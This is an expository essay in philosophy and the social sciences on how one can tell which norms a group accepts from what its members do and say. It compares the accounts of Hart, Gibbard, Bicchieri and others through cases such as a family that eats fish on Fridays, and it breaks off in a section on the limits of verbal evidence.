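# Inferring the norms people accept from what they do and what they say

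## The norms people follow and the norms they can state

A norm is a standard that marks some conduct as required, forbidden or permitted for a group of people. Norms cover how people dress, worship, share food and bury their dead, and many are not written into law. Sociologists, anthropologists, lawyers and philosophers have tried to identify the norms a given group lives by, relying on what people say, what they regularly do, and what happens when someone breaks a norm. These sources often conflict, because people ignore some of the norms they state and follow others they couldn't put into words.

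*Shared Norms and Nomotrophic Behaviour* (Passerini Glazel, 2015) gives the example of a family that eats fish every Friday. The family may be following a Catholic norm, or it may simply have a habit, perhaps one that began when earlier generations followed the norm and continued after the family stopped following it. One could add a third possibility, that the local market sells fish on Fridays. A guest who came to dinner every week for a year could see the same meals in all three cases.

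The family's weekly fish meal is a *regularity*, a repeated pattern of conduct, whatever its cause. The *norm*, if there is one, is the standard that the family should eat fish (or at least no meat) on Fridays. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, define a norm in much the same way and stress that it need not depend on any law or institution, so the Friday norm can exist even if nobody outside the family enforces it.

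An *accepted norm* is one that people treat as binding, which they show in how they act and how they respond to breaches. Suppose the father serves roast pork one Friday and the grandmother tells him off. Passerini Glazel counts such a rebuke as a good clue that the family has a norm about Fridays, at least from the standpoint of the person giving it. The grandmother may treat the norm as binding while the teenagers eat whatever is on the table. So anyone who claims that a norm is accepted always needs to specify who accepts it.

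*Norm consciousness* covers the norms people are aware of having and can put into words, whether or not they follow them. A son who has drifted from the Church may be able to explain the Friday norm and think of it as his own, yet still eat a ham sandwich at work on a Friday. A *stated norm* is one that somebody expresses, sincerely or not. When the father tells a visiting priest "we never have meat on Fridays", he states a norm, perhaps only to please the priest.

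The last term is *sanction*, a response that makes a breach unpleasant for the person who committed it, anywhere from a raised eyebrow to a fine. The grandmother's scolding is one. An unpleasant consequence is not a sanction unless it is intended as a response to the breach. Röhl's German textbook on the sociology of law, *Norm und verhaltenstheoretische Erklärungsansätze*, illustrates this with a case from the sociologist Gerd Spittler, in which a husband comes home unusually late and his wife offers him no hot supper. She has sanctioned him if she means to punish him, but not if she just finds it too much trouble to cook again. Röhl requires that the offender feel the response and that the people around him intend him to take it as a response to what he did, so gossip behind his back does not count.

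Philosophers disagree about what it means to accept a norm. Some explain acceptance by people's conduct, and others by their beliefs and expectations. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) explain it by a social process of "norming", which they do not reduce to either.

### Stated or not, accepted or not

People can state a norm without accepting it and accept one without stating it, so there are four possible combinations of stating and accepting. Lo Presti (2019) argues at length for this distinction in *Conceptual Confusions and Causal Dynamics*, but he calls a stated norm a "rule" and uses "norm" only for what people treat as correct in practice. His examples fit the four cases well.

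A norm can be both stated and accepted. For example, someone with authority announces that bank employees should wear neckties at work, and the employees wear them, expecting colleagues to think badly of anyone who doesn't.

A norm can be stated without being accepted. The sanitation department puts up signs against littering, for example, but people go on dropping their wrappers and nobody minds. People can fail to accept the regulation without ever having considered and rejected it. Lo Presti also describes a stronger case, in which the accepted norm contradicts the stated one. The law forbids smuggling, but a whole community buys smuggled goods and regards this as the correct thing to do.

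Littering is also an example of the reverse case, a norm that people accept but nobody states. On a street with no signs, where no one has ever discussed littering, a person who drops a wrapper still gets a hard look from everyone who saw it.

Finally, conduct can be regular with no norm behind it, stated or accepted. In Röhl's example, nearly everyone carries an umbrella in the rain, and the only consequence of not carrying one is getting wet. Röhl takes a weightier example from the anthropologist Siegfried Nadel. In some small tribal societies almost every adult is married, although no norm requires it. The unmarried have little standing, nobody to help with the work, and no children to look after them when they are sick or old. Their neighbours do not intend these disadvantages as a penalty, but they still keep almost everyone married. So even a very strong regularity, with serious disadvantages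 for those who deviate, can exist without a norm.

One objection to this scheme is that stating a norm is also something people do, so saying and doing can't be separated. Lo Presti replies that what a sentence expresses is different from what uttering it brings about. An official can say "Do not litter!" and be understood, yet the street can stay as dirty as before. This seems right, and it still allows influence in both directions. A sign sometimes changes what people treat as correct, and people who feel strongly about litter sometimes put up a sign.

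The Friday family could fall under any of the four cases. A devout household that explains the norm to its children and keeps it both states and accepts the norm. A lapsed household that professes the norm to the priest but eats pork on Fridays when he is away states it without accepting it. A third household accepts the norm without stating it: nobody has ever mentioned Fridays, but everyone goes painfully silent if pork is served. A fourth buys whatever the market has in, so its Friday meals reflect no norm, just as people's use of umbrellas doesn't.

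### A norm and the sentence that expresses it

The German sociologist Theodor Geiger made this distinction in 1947 when he separated a norm from what he called a norm sentence, the words that express it. His example was a statute that the public ignores, for whatever reason, and that the authorities make no effort to enforce. The legislature passed it properly and it is still in the statute book, but Geiger considered it valid only on paper, because neither the public nor the state still regards it as obligatory.

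In *Athetic Validity*, the Italian philosopher Amedeo Conte (2019) reads Geiger as holding that a norm sentence is neither sufficient nor necessary for a norm to exist. A dead statute has the sentence without the norm, and communities keep some customs before anybody words them. Conte calls the validity of a norm that holds without anyone having laid it down "athetic".

In many legal systems, a neglected statute is still the law, and a prosecutor could revive it. But a statute can be legally valid without people accepting the norm it expresses, and only their acceptance is about how they live. Even the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who firmly separated validity from effectiveness, allowed that a legal norm can lose its validity if nobody ever applies or obeys it. Passerini Glazel thinks social norms in general gradually disappear in a similar way, when people repeatedly breach them and nobody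 reacts. This would explain the version of the Friday family example in which the habit survived but the norm did not.

Norm sentences also have different origins, which their wording does not always reveal. Geiger distinguished sentences that proclaim a new norm, which people must then come to accept, from sentences that put an existing custom into words. Röhl adds that the first person to put a norm into words is sometimes the sociologist observing the group. "This family does not eat meat on Fridays" might then be the family's own maxim, or it might be a guest's hypothesis that the family has never heard and might not recognise.

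### Rules people practise and could not formulate

Some norms go unstated only because nobody has had occasion to mention them. People can state the norm about littering, for example, if someone asks. The Italian comparative lawyer Rodolfo Sacco was interested in rules that people practise without being fully aware of them, and that they could not formulate if they tried. He called these rules *cryptotypes*, a word he took from the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, and treated them as part of what he called mute law, the law that operates in a society without words.

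His best-known example concerns when a buyer becomes the owner of goods. Ferrari (2012), in *Transfer of Title (Movable Goods)*, sets out how the official rules differ between France and Germany. In French law the contract of sale itself normally transfers ownership, without delivery. In German law the contract only creates obligations, and ownership passes by a separate legal act that includes handing over the goods. This act is "abstract", meaning that it transfers ownership even if the contract turns out to be invalid. A German seller who has delivered under a void contract therefore no longer owns the goods and has to rely on a claim for unjust enrichment.

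Sacco studied how French law in practice treats gifts made by handing something over, payments of what was not owed, and the performance of obligations. He concluded that the German rule, under which delivery by itself transfers ownership, also operates in France, though lawyers there do not state it. One possible argument is that if a person hands over a thing he never owed and must then sue for its return as an undue payment, ownership seems to have passed with the thing, even though no valid debt required the delivery.

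Sacco's account has the advantage of explaining several French results with one rule. But a scholar who starts from the German formula may be inclined to find it in French law, and French lawyers have their own explanation of the same results. Ferrari's survey partly supports Sacco. Both official principles have exceptions, and parties can contract around them, so the two systems are closer than those principles suggest. However, they meet at a middle position where ownership passes on delivery under a *valid* contract, which is not quite the rule Sacco claimed to have found.

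The French case is one example, and every speaker of a language supplies another. Pasa and Morra, in *Implicit Legal Norms*, repeat one of Sacco's: English speakers say "three dark suits" and never "three suits dark", and few of them could state the rule, though they can tell at once that the second phrase is wrong. With unspoken norms, too, people often judge a single case confidently but state the general rule wrongly or not at all. Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher of social norms, has likewise described norms as a kind of grammar of social interactions, a comparison that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* takes up. Social norms resemble grammar more in how people know them than in what happens when someone breaks them. A foreigner who says "three suits dark" will get a smile or a correction, whereas the father with the roast pork gets blamed.

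Pasa and Morra also report that lawyers find it harder to free themselves from the cryptotypes of their own system than from rules they know they have. This is plausible, since it is difficult to argue against a rule that nobody has noticed. Direct questions will therefore miss some of the norms that people find hardest to abandon, and an inquirer has to look for them by comparing groups and observing how people react to breaches.

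Sacco went further. He held that if no statute, court or scholar has ever addressed a legal question, but any normal judge would decide it the same way, the norm already exists before the first judgment. In such a case we have no conduct to observe and can only predict what people would do. This can be called acceptance if a settled readiness to act and react is enough, but the evidence is much weaker than in the case of the grandmother, who actually complained.

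### Accepted does not mean right

"People here accept norm N" is a factual claim about people, which evidence can support or undermine. It does not imply that N is a good norm or that anyone ought to follow it.

The same sentence can lay down a norm or report one, so the difference is easy to miss. When the grandmother says "in this house one does not eat meat on a Friday", she is laying down the norm. When an anthropologist writes the same sentence in a notebook, she is reporting that the norm is in force there, and she can eat meat on Fridays at home without contradicting herself. Conte calls the first a sentence *of* the ought and the second a sentence *on* the ought. The second kind describes which norms hold and is not itself a norm.

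An investigator can establish beyond doubt that a community accepts a norm and still think the norm abhorrent. Sripada and Stich report that some societies permit certain kinds of violence against women, children or members of marginalised castes. They also contrast the Semai of the Malaysian rain forest, who forbid hitting and even insults, with the Yanomamö of South America, who permit violence to settle conflicts and prize displays of bravado in a fight. The accounts of the Semai and the Yanomamö can both be true. They do not show that each norm is right for the people who accept it. A relativist might claim this, but would need a separate argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that the norms prevailing in a community can be more or less fair or reasonable, and that people can criticise and change them. Such criticism would make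 little sense if accepting a norm were enough to make it right.

The factual question is hard even by itself. *A note on norms and evidence* treats norms as explanatory hypotheses, to be tested by looking for links between a regularity and signs of normative force, such as what people believe, what they criticise and which norms they state. An investigator first has to settle what acceptance is, because otherwise the hypothesis is unclear. Then she gathers what people say about their norms, and observes what they do and how they react when somebody does otherwise. She weighs these clues against each other, and sometimes they conflict. When the father professes the Friday norm and serves pork, she has to decide whether to go by his words or his conduct. Her choice may depend on whether she wants to predict what he will serve next Friday or to cook dinner for him.

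## Deciding what counts as accepting a norm

In Sudan in 2006, 89.3 percent of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone genital cutting, but only 23.7 percent supported the practice. In Chad in 2004, 44.9 percent had undergone it and 49.4 percent supported it. Bicchieri (2017) recalls in *Diagnosing Norms* that these survey results puzzled a friend at UNICEF. An investigator who judges acceptance by what people do will report that Sudanese women accept a norm of cutting, while one who judges it by what people approve of will report that most of them don't. Both have read the figures correctly, but they mean different things by acceptance. Philosophers have offered at least five accounts of what to look for that give different answers in cases like these.

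### Conduct and criticism

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked how a group with a rule differs from a group with a habit. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he compared people who go to the cinema on Saturday nights with a congregation whose men bare their heads in church. Both groups behave regularly, but only the congregation has a rule. For Hart, a group has a rule if:

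1. most members behave as the rule requires when the occasion arises, though not without exception;
2. members criticise people who deviate, and put pressure on people who are about to;
3. members generally regard the deviation as a good reason for the criticism, and so do most of the people they criticise.

At least some members must therefore see the conduct as a standard for the whole group, which Hart called the internal aspect of rules. He did not mean a feeling of compulsion. A chess player may feel nothing when she moves her queen correctly, but she will object if her opponent moves a queen like a knight, and admit the fault if she does it herself. Hart left open how many members must take this attitude, and thought the question no more worrying than how many hairs a man can have and still be bald.

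The best-known objection comes from *Social Rules and Legal Theory* (Dworkin, 1972), which argues that people can share a moral view without basing it on a shared practice. Churchgoers may think that men must take their hats off in church only because that is what men there do. But they also think it wrong to lie, and would think so even if most people lied. Dworkin called the agreement about hats conventional morality and the agreement about lying concurrent morality. A vegetarian may even assert a duty not to kill animals while knowing that hardly anyone recognises it. Even with the hat rule, if half the congregation thinks baby boys must take off their bonnets and the other half disagrees, each side claims to be stating the rule though neither can point to a common practice.

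Hart later narrowed his claim to "conventional" social rules, as *In Defense of the Practice Theory* (Lovett, 2019) notes. A rule is conventional in this sense when the group's general conformity is part of each member's reason for accepting it. This excludes the rule against lying, but that matters less to an investigator than to a legal philosopher. Dworkin himself allowed that a sociologist could correctly report such a rule, since people mostly tell the truth, cite the rule and condemn liars. His complaint was about what the members mean when they appeal to a duty. Dworkin's distinction between the two kinds of rule is still useful for prediction. The hat norm might not survive if half the men kept their hats on, but people could go on condemning lies even if lying were common for a long time. In the bonnet case, the investigator should report a norm about grown men and a disagreement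 about babies.

A different worry is that Hart's conditions are too easy to meet. *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (Kaplan 2021) adapts a counterexample by G. J. Warnock from cricket to baseball. Fielders usually come closer when a weak batter is up, and players and fans criticise a fielder who doesn't, but no rule requires it. Matthew Kramer and Leslie Green both replied in 1999 that there is such a rule, although it isn't one of the rules of baseball. They may be right, but "you played that badly" and "you broke a rule" are different criticisms. An investigator who hears a fielder criticised needs to find out which the critic meant.

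### What people would say in open discussion

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), tied acceptance to what people say when they work out together how to act. Roughly, a person accepts a norm if:

1. she is ready to avow it sincerely in a discussion where nobody constrains what she says;
2. her avowal comes partly from an effort to keep her positions consistent with one another;
3. the norm tends to guide her conduct, although other motives may win.

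Gibbard's book links accepting a norm to speech because its larger project is to analyze normative judgments as expressions of the norms a speaker accepts. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, treats that analysis as the book's central claim.

Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from being *in the grip* of one, where a norm influences what a person does whether or not she would defend it. He used the distinction to interpret Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. The other person was an actor who received no shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 volunteers went to the top of the scale, many visibly distressed. On Gibbard's reading, they accepted a norm against hurting someone like this, and would have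 said so in a calm discussion, but they were in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation. Anyone who judged them by their conduct alone would, on this reading, conclude that they accepted a norm they rejected.

The account has trouble with norms that people cannot put into words. If Sacco was right about French lawyers, they follow a rule on the transfer of ownership that none of them could avow. A defender can say that the lawyers are in the grip of the rule, a state that needs no language and that Gibbard thought even dogs could be in. But Birch (2016), in *The Descent of Moral Sentiment*, suggests that being in the grip of a norm covers a wide range of states, from bare motivational tendencies to much more sophisticated ways of guiding action. If so, a dog that stays off the sofa and a judge who follows an unstated rule are both in the grip of a norm but have little else in common.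 An investigator who reports that people are in the grip of a norm still has to explain how it guides their actions.

### Expectations about other people

Bicchieri doesn't require people to approve of a norm at all. A rule is a social norm for them if they prefer to follow it on condition that:

1. they believe most people in their reference network follow it (an empirical expectation);
2. they believe most people in that network think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation).

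To prefer something, in this sense, is to choose it all things considered. Someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it prefers vanilla. Similarly, a mother may prefer to hit her child in front of the neighbours even though she hates doing it. Her *reference network* consists of the people who matter to her for this choice, and they may live far away. Bicchieri describes a Pakistani man who had lived in Milan for twenty years and killed his daughter over the family's honour. He cared what relatives and friends in his village thought, not what his Italian neighbours thought.

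On this account, changing what people expect of one another should change what they do. But the grandmother of the Friday family might go on eating fish even if the whole parish switched to pork, in which case she is not following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. Bicchieri says the same of Jews who keep the dietary laws whether or not other Jews do. Her conditions therefore cover only some of the norms that people treat as binding.

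In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood argued against the conditional-preference account with an invented people, the Chastians. *Norms, Attitudes, and Compliance*, a review by Galoob and Hill (2015), summarises the case. The Chastians live chastely, but they would want to live unchastely if everyone else did so and expected it of them. They have the conditional preference, yet it would be absurd to say they have a norm of unchastity.

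One reply is to require that people actually hold the two expectations, which the Chastians don't. But Bicchieri also says that a norm can exist while nobody follows it, when the expectations happen not to be met. She would then need some way to tell a dormant norm from one that is merely possible, perhaps a history of compliance or common knowledge of the rule.

Southwood and Eriksson (2011) offer a more realistic case in *Norms and Conventions*. A closeted lesbian may long to come out if other lesbians do, without thinking that she or anyone else must, so a conditional desire is not enough for accepting a norm. The case is a weaker objection to Bicchieri's full definition, because the woman's wish does not depend on whether others think she ought to come out.

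### Attitudes that the group knows it shares

Brennan and his co-authors keep the critical attitude from Hart's account and drop the requirement that people conform. For them a principle is a norm in a group if and only if:

1. a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that correspond to it;
2. a significant proportion of the members know that a significant proportion have them.

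Normative attitudes include judging that an act is forbidden, expecting others to refrain from it, and resenting them when they don't. Southwood and Eriksson had earlier explained that a person with such attitudes regards some responses as right and others as wrong, is disposed to criticise people who do wrong, and regards such criticism as legitimate.

The account also easily covers Dworkin's example of lying. If people condemn lies and know that others do too, they have a norm against lying, whatever they base it on. Brennan and his co-authors call it a moral norm if people justify it independently of any social practice, and a social norm if such a practice is part of the justification.

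In *What Are Social Norms?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) object that attitudes can match by accident. In their example, each member of a group dreams that all the others expect a certain act. They wake up believing this, start to expect the act from one another, and behave accordingly. The members now share an attitude and a practice, but they have done nothing together that could have created a norm.

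On the first morning the group has no norm, because a norm requires the members to know what the others think, and a belief that comes from a dream is not knowledge, even if it turns out to be true. After a week of watching one another, the members may well know what the others think. If they do, Brennan and his co-authors have to say that a norm exists. This is only a minor problem for their account, because by then the members have also been showing one another what they expect.

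### Norms that people make by communicating

Dietrich and Spiekermann compare norms with promises and contracts, which exist because somebody did something. They define a social norm as a requirement that rests on a *social norming process*. In their basic version, a group creates a norm if:

1. enough members express to enough members that they want the conduct to be obligatory;
2. the members they address perceive this, meaning that they come to believe it because of what the others expressed.

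People can express a norm without words. Londoners maintain the norm of standing on the right of an escalator by tutting, or by saying "excuse me" in a certain tone. The process can also have taken place in the past, but people have to renew it from time to time. Eighty years ago, men in Western Europe had to wear their hair short. Fewer people now express that demand, and others ignore those who do, so the norm no longer exists.

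Counting supporters does not establish that such a process took place. Suppose three people share a flat and "enough" means two. Ann tells Ben that everyone must wash up after eating. Later, while Ann is out, Ben tells Carl the same thing. Two of the three have voiced support, but only Ben knows of both statements, so the flat has no norm yet. It would have one if Ann had also heard Ben say it.

One difficulty is that people can express a wish they don't have. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that a contract binds even a party who signed it with secret doubts. For readers who find this unconvincing, they describe two stricter versions, one in which the wish must be genuine and one in which the audience must believe that it is.

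### Three hard cases

Suppose a mafia boss orders a neighbourhood to paint its front doors blue. Everyone obeys only from fear, everyone knows this, and nobody thinks that doors ought to be blue. On Hart's account, there is no rule. He imagined a king, Rex, whose subjects obey his threats without any view about whether obedience is right, and he treated their obedience as only a kind of habit. Gibbard would agree, as would Brennan's group, since the residents would not defend the rule and don't resent a neighbour with a red door. Sripada and Stich's view also suggests this, because they hold that people are motivated to comply with norms as ends in themselves and not only to avoid trouble.

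Bicchieri's answer is less certain because it depends on who belongs to the reference network. If only the residents do, there seems to be no social norm, since they don't believe that their neighbours think doors ought to be blue. But she lets the network include anyone with the power to influence the choice, and if the boss and his men make up most of it, both expectations could be in place. Dietrich and Spiekermann, who invented the case, expect frightened people to give mixed signals, such as painting the door with a sour face, and then no norm arises. If everybody faked enthusiasm perfectly, the basic version of their account would count the practice as a norm, but both stricter versions would not.

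*Explaining Norms* gives the example of a rule against urinating in public swimming pools. All the swimmers condemn the practice, know that others condemn it, and do it anyway. Brennan and his co-authors say that the norm exists, and Gibbard would say that each swimmer accepts it. On Hart's account there is no rule, because the swimmers don't generally conform to it. Dietrich and Spiekermann could say there is a norm if enough swimmers make their disapproval clear to enough others.

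For Bicchieri, whether the swimmers have a social norm depends on what they believe about one another. If they know how common the practice is, they lack the empirical expectation, and the norm may exist but go unfollowed until they gain it. If each swimmer thinks the others abstain, both expectations are in place. Since the swimmers still don't comply, they lack the conditional preference, and there is no social norm.

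Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases where each person privately rejects a rule but thinks the others hold it. For example, parents in a village might hit disobedient children in public even though each privately opposes it and is sure that the others believe in it. Something like this may be common. Bicchieri cites a UNICEF study in which, in the median country, half of the caregivers who disapproved of corporal punishment used it anyway. She counts the village's rule as a social norm, because her conditions depend on what people believe about others, not on whether those beliefs are true. Brennan's group must deny that it is a norm, since nobody has the required attitude and so nobody can know that others have it. Gibbard would say that no parent accepts the rule, though some may be in its grip. Dietrich and Spiekermann count it as a norm, unless the wish has to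 be genuine.

Hart's conditions are hard to apply to the village. Suppose the parents also scold anyone who is lenient, and the lenient parents apologise, but nobody thinks the scolding is justified. People in experiments have similarly enforced norms they privately reject. Everything an observer could record is consistent with a rule. In a later postscript, Hart described acceptance as a standing disposition to treat the conduct as a guide and as a standard of criticism. This does not settle whether the parents accept the norm, because a parent can be disposed to use a standard in public while thinking it a bad one.

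| Account | Everyone obeys only from fear | Everyone endorses, nobody keeps | Everyone privately rejects, but thinks the others hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart's practice account | No rule | No rule | Unclear: a rule in public, not in private |
| Gibbard's account | Not accepted | Accepted | Not accepted, though some may be in its grip |
| Bicchieri's conditional preferences | No social norm, unless the boss's men dominate the network | Dormant norm at most | Social norm |
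| Brennan and co-authors' shared attitudes | No norm | Norm | No norm |
| The social norming process | Norm only if the show of support is perfect | Norm, if people voice their disapproval | Norm, unless the wish must be genuine |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about fear, so an investigator who finds only fear behind a pattern can usually deny that people accept a norm. The accounts disagree most about the village, where the best choice depends on what the investigator wants to know. Bicchieri's account suits someone who hopes to change what the parents do, because it focuses on the false belief that keeps them hitting. Gibbard's is better for someone who wants to know what the parents think is right, since Bicchieri's would mislead them about that.

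### One person's acceptance and a group's

On Gibbard's account, which is about individuals, the decisive evidence would be what a person says, and how she defends it across examples, when nobody present can punish or reward her for the answer. Bicchieri's conditions also concern individuals, but in relation to a network, so the same rule can be a social norm for one villager and a moral conviction for another. To tell which it is, an investigator would have to change people's expectations and see whether their conduct changes too. When such an experiment isn't possible, Bicchieri suggests asking people what they would do if most others behaved differently, although measuring expectations has its own problems.

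The other accounts concern the group. For Hart, the best evidence is a record of a series of breaches, showing who objected and whether the offender accepted the criticism. On the account from Brennan's group, an investigator would need to learn what members think and what they know about one another's thinking. On Dietrich and Spiekermann's basic version, private opinions are irrelevant, and the investigator needs to establish who expressed what in front of whom.

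Evidence that a group has a norm does not show that every member accepts it. Oxford dons have a norm of passing the port to the left, and Southwood and Eriksson note that it would be absurd if a single dissenting don could abolish it. Finding that all the members hold the same attitude is also not enough to show that the group has a norm. If every resident of a street privately thought that people ought to sweep the pavement, but none had ever shown it, neither Brennan and colleagues nor Dietrich and Spiekermann would say that the street had a norm.

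The Sudanese figures leave both questions open. Bicchieri considers several explanations of the gap. The women may have hidden their opposition, each thinking she was alone. They may have known one another's opinions and had their daughters cut because others forced them to. Or the practice may have been so widespread that they never considered an alternative. These explanations correspond roughly to the village of reluctant parents, the blue doors, and a custom with no norm behind it. The surveys asked the women only about their own attitudes. Asking what each woman thought the others believed would have helped to tell the explanations apart.

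## Why behaviour gives clues to a norm but does not entail it

Suppose an investigator has settled on one account of acceptance and wants to know whether the Friday family accepts a norm about Fridays. She has watched them eat fish at twenty Friday dinners out of twenty. Her evidence *entails* that they accept the norm only if there is no possible case in which she has the same evidence and they accept no such norm. One such case is enough to show that the evidence does not entail acceptance, and such cases are easy to find.

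### The same dinner for different reasons

A cook who accepts the Friday norm still has to know that it is Friday, be able to get fish, and care more about the norm than about the ham in the fridge. This suggests an argument:

1. What a person does results jointly from the norms she accepts, what she wants, what she believes and what she is able to do.
2. For almost any act, some combination of these that includes the norm would produce it, and so would some combination that does not.
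3. Someone who observes only the act cannot tell which combination produced it.
4. The act therefore does not entail that she accepts the norm.

The argument rests mostly on premise 2. A cook who accepts no norm may serve fish out of habit or because of the local market, as described above, but also because of her wants and beliefs. One such cook loves fish, while another would prefer pork but believes that her devout mother-in-law is coming. Both serve haddock, and so does a cook who dislikes fish but accepts the norm. The premise also holds for pork, since a cook who accepts the norm will serve it if she mistakenly thinks it is Thursday.

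Passerini Glazel calls conduct that conforms to a norm "semiotically mute". Even when a norm leads the family to eat fish, eating it does not express the norm. Bicchieri makes a related point about collective practices in *Norms in the Wild*, warning against confusing the observer's point of view with the actor's. For example, Friday dinners may help hold a parish together, but that does not show that any family eats fish for that reason or has even noticed the effect.

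The opposite mistake is to find norms everywhere by assuming whatever norm would explain an act. *The Behavior of Information* quotes the economists Ernst Fehr and Ivo Schurtenberger, who warn that unless researchers identify the relevant norms cleanly, they can rationalise almost any behaviour as driven by norms, and the concept then explains nothing.

### Twenty Fridays and the next one

Even if the investigator somehow knows that the family follows a rule about Friday dinners, she still has to find out which rule. The twentieth dinner was on 18 December, none of the twenty fell on a major feast, and the next Friday is Christmas Day.

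| Rule | The twenty observed Fridays | Christmas Day |
|---|---|---|
| A. Eat fish every Friday. | Fish required | Fish required |
| B. Eat fish every Friday, but on a major feast eat what you like. | Fish required | Anything allowed |
| C. Eat fish every Friday up to 18 December, and pork every Friday after that. | Fish required | Pork required |

Rule C is silly, but Rule B is not, since Catholic law itself lifts the duty to abstain from meat when certain major feasts fall on a Friday. The general argument runs as follows:

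1. Any record of conduct covers a finite number of occasions.
2. A rule also applies to occasions outside the record.
3. For any finite record, there are endlessly many rules that agree on every recorded occasion and disagree about others.
4. The record therefore does not entail which rule people are following.

Premise 3 follows from arithmetic. Even if a rule could only require fish or pork each Friday, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences for the next ten Fridays, and for each sequence there would be a rule that also fits the first twenty Fridays.

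The argument is best known from the philosophy of language. Ludwig Wittgenstein presented it as a paradox in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A rule seems unable to determine what to do, because "every course of action can be made to accord with the rule", in the passage that Pelland (2019) quotes in *Grounding Normativity in Biology*. Saul Kripke gave it an arithmetical form in 1982, which Verheggen summarises in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which works like this:

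x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition.

Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about the woman makes it true that she meant addition. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) rejects this and argues that there are real facts about meaning, even though nobody can reduce them to facts of another kind. An investigator of norms needs only the weaker claim that her past answers alone do not reveal which function she meant, which is consistent with Boghossian's view.

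The philosopher Robert Brandom called this problem *gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing oddly shaped electoral districts to get a desired result. He was arguing against the theory that a norm is just a regularity in what people do. If the family eats pork on Christmas Day, they break the regularity that Rule A describes and continue the one that Rule C describes. Nothing in the twenty dinners singles out one of these regularities as the norm, so the theory gives no way to tell whether the pork was a mistake.

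Punishments do not remove the difficulty, because a punishment can also fit more than one norm. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, imagines John and Emma, members of a community that has no concepts yet. John points at something and utters the sounds "that's red", and Emma later punishes him. She may be punishing him for breaking a commitment to say "that's not blue", or one that involves an artificial colour word such as "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain time and to blue things otherwise. Similarly, if the father had served pork in October and the grandmother had scolded him, her scolding would have fitted Rules A, B and C equally well.

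Pietro Salis defends Brandom in *Rules Without Words*, a collection edited by Bojanić, Loddo and Zubčić (2019). He argues that a sanction changes what the offender is entitled to do, rather than merely hurting him, as when a community bars him from its weekly festival. A sanction can do this only because people who act and people who judge them have expectations of one another. Salis's account may well explain how a community can have one definite norm. It helps an outside observer less, because she would have to understand those expectations before she could recognise the sanction. Salis himself thinks that only participants in a practice genuinely understand its rules.

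### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

The investigator can learn something by waiting until Christmas, when Rules A and C require different dinners. Other pairs of rules never differ in what they require. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two systems of English grammar under which exactly the same sentences are well formed. The boys at one Danish school learn English by one system, and the boys at another school learn it by the other. Both systems *fit* the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it, by which Quine means that it plays a causal role in their speech. Recording more of the boys' sentences would never reveal which system a boy had learned.

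Different norms can likewise require the same behaviour. One household might have a rule against eating meat on the weekday of the Crucifixion, and another a rule against eating it on the last day of the working week, so both abstain on Fridays. An investigator could tell them apart by asking what each would do if the working week ended on Thursday. Quine thought that roughly this sort of evidence was needed before it made sense to say that someone was implicitly guided by one rule rather than another that fits the same behaviour. The difference has to show up in people's dispositions beyond conforming, such as which inferences they would accept.

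Quine also held that a rule guides a person only if she knows it and can state it. By this standard, no rules of grammar guide native speakers of English except the few they remember from school, and no hidden rule about delivery guides Sacco's French lawyers. Noam Chomsky allowed for a middle position, in which people are guided by rules they cannot state. King says that most philosophers think Chomsky answered Quine's criticisms, but disputes this in *Quine and Chomsky*. Anyone who believes in unspoken norms needs something like Chomsky's position, so Quine's definition of guiding is too narrow to cover such norms. But his demand for evidence is fair. An investigator who claims that an unspoken norm guides people should be able to name something besides their conformity that would be different if the norm did not guide them.

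### A breach does not refute a norm

People also break norms that they accept:

1. To accept a norm is to treat some conduct as required, which is not the same as always doing it.
2. Temptation, fear, forgetfulness or lack of means can lead a person to do something else.
3. She can therefore accept a norm at the very moment she breaks it, so the breach does not refute her acceptance.

The father who eats a bacon roll at a motorway café on a Friday, and feels ashamed of it, breaks a norm he seems to accept. Passerini Glazel describes people who break or evade a norm while acting with reference to it. A thief works in secret because the law punishes theft. A card cheat pulls an ace from his sleeve, and the ace is worth something only because of the rules he is breaking. A tax avoider studies the tax code in order to escape it. In all three cases the norm helps to explain conduct that does not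 comply with it or defeats its purpose. This does not show that any of them accepts the norm, since the thief, for example, may only be afraid of prison.

Premise 1 fits some accounts of acceptance better than others. As with the swimmers, widespread breaches would count against the existence of a rule on Hart's account, and on Bicchieri's they could show that people lack the conditional preference. But to reach Bicchieri's conclusion, observers would also need to know what people expected of one another, and they can't learn that from a breach alone.

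Allowing for breaches makes it even harder to identify a rule. Suppose the family had eaten pork on the thirteenth Friday. The investigator could say that they follow Rule A and slipped once, or that they follow a rule with an exception for that date. The more slips she allows for, the more rules fit her record. Computer scientists have studied this problem formally in trying to infer people's goals from their choices.

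### What people say is not proof either

A father who tells a priest that his family never eats meat on Fridays may be lying. His son may say the same thing sincerely but be wrong about his own behaviour, because he has never noticed the meat in his Friday sandwiches. A child may repeat the sentence from a catechism without having a view about it. All three could use the same words as someone who accepts the norm.

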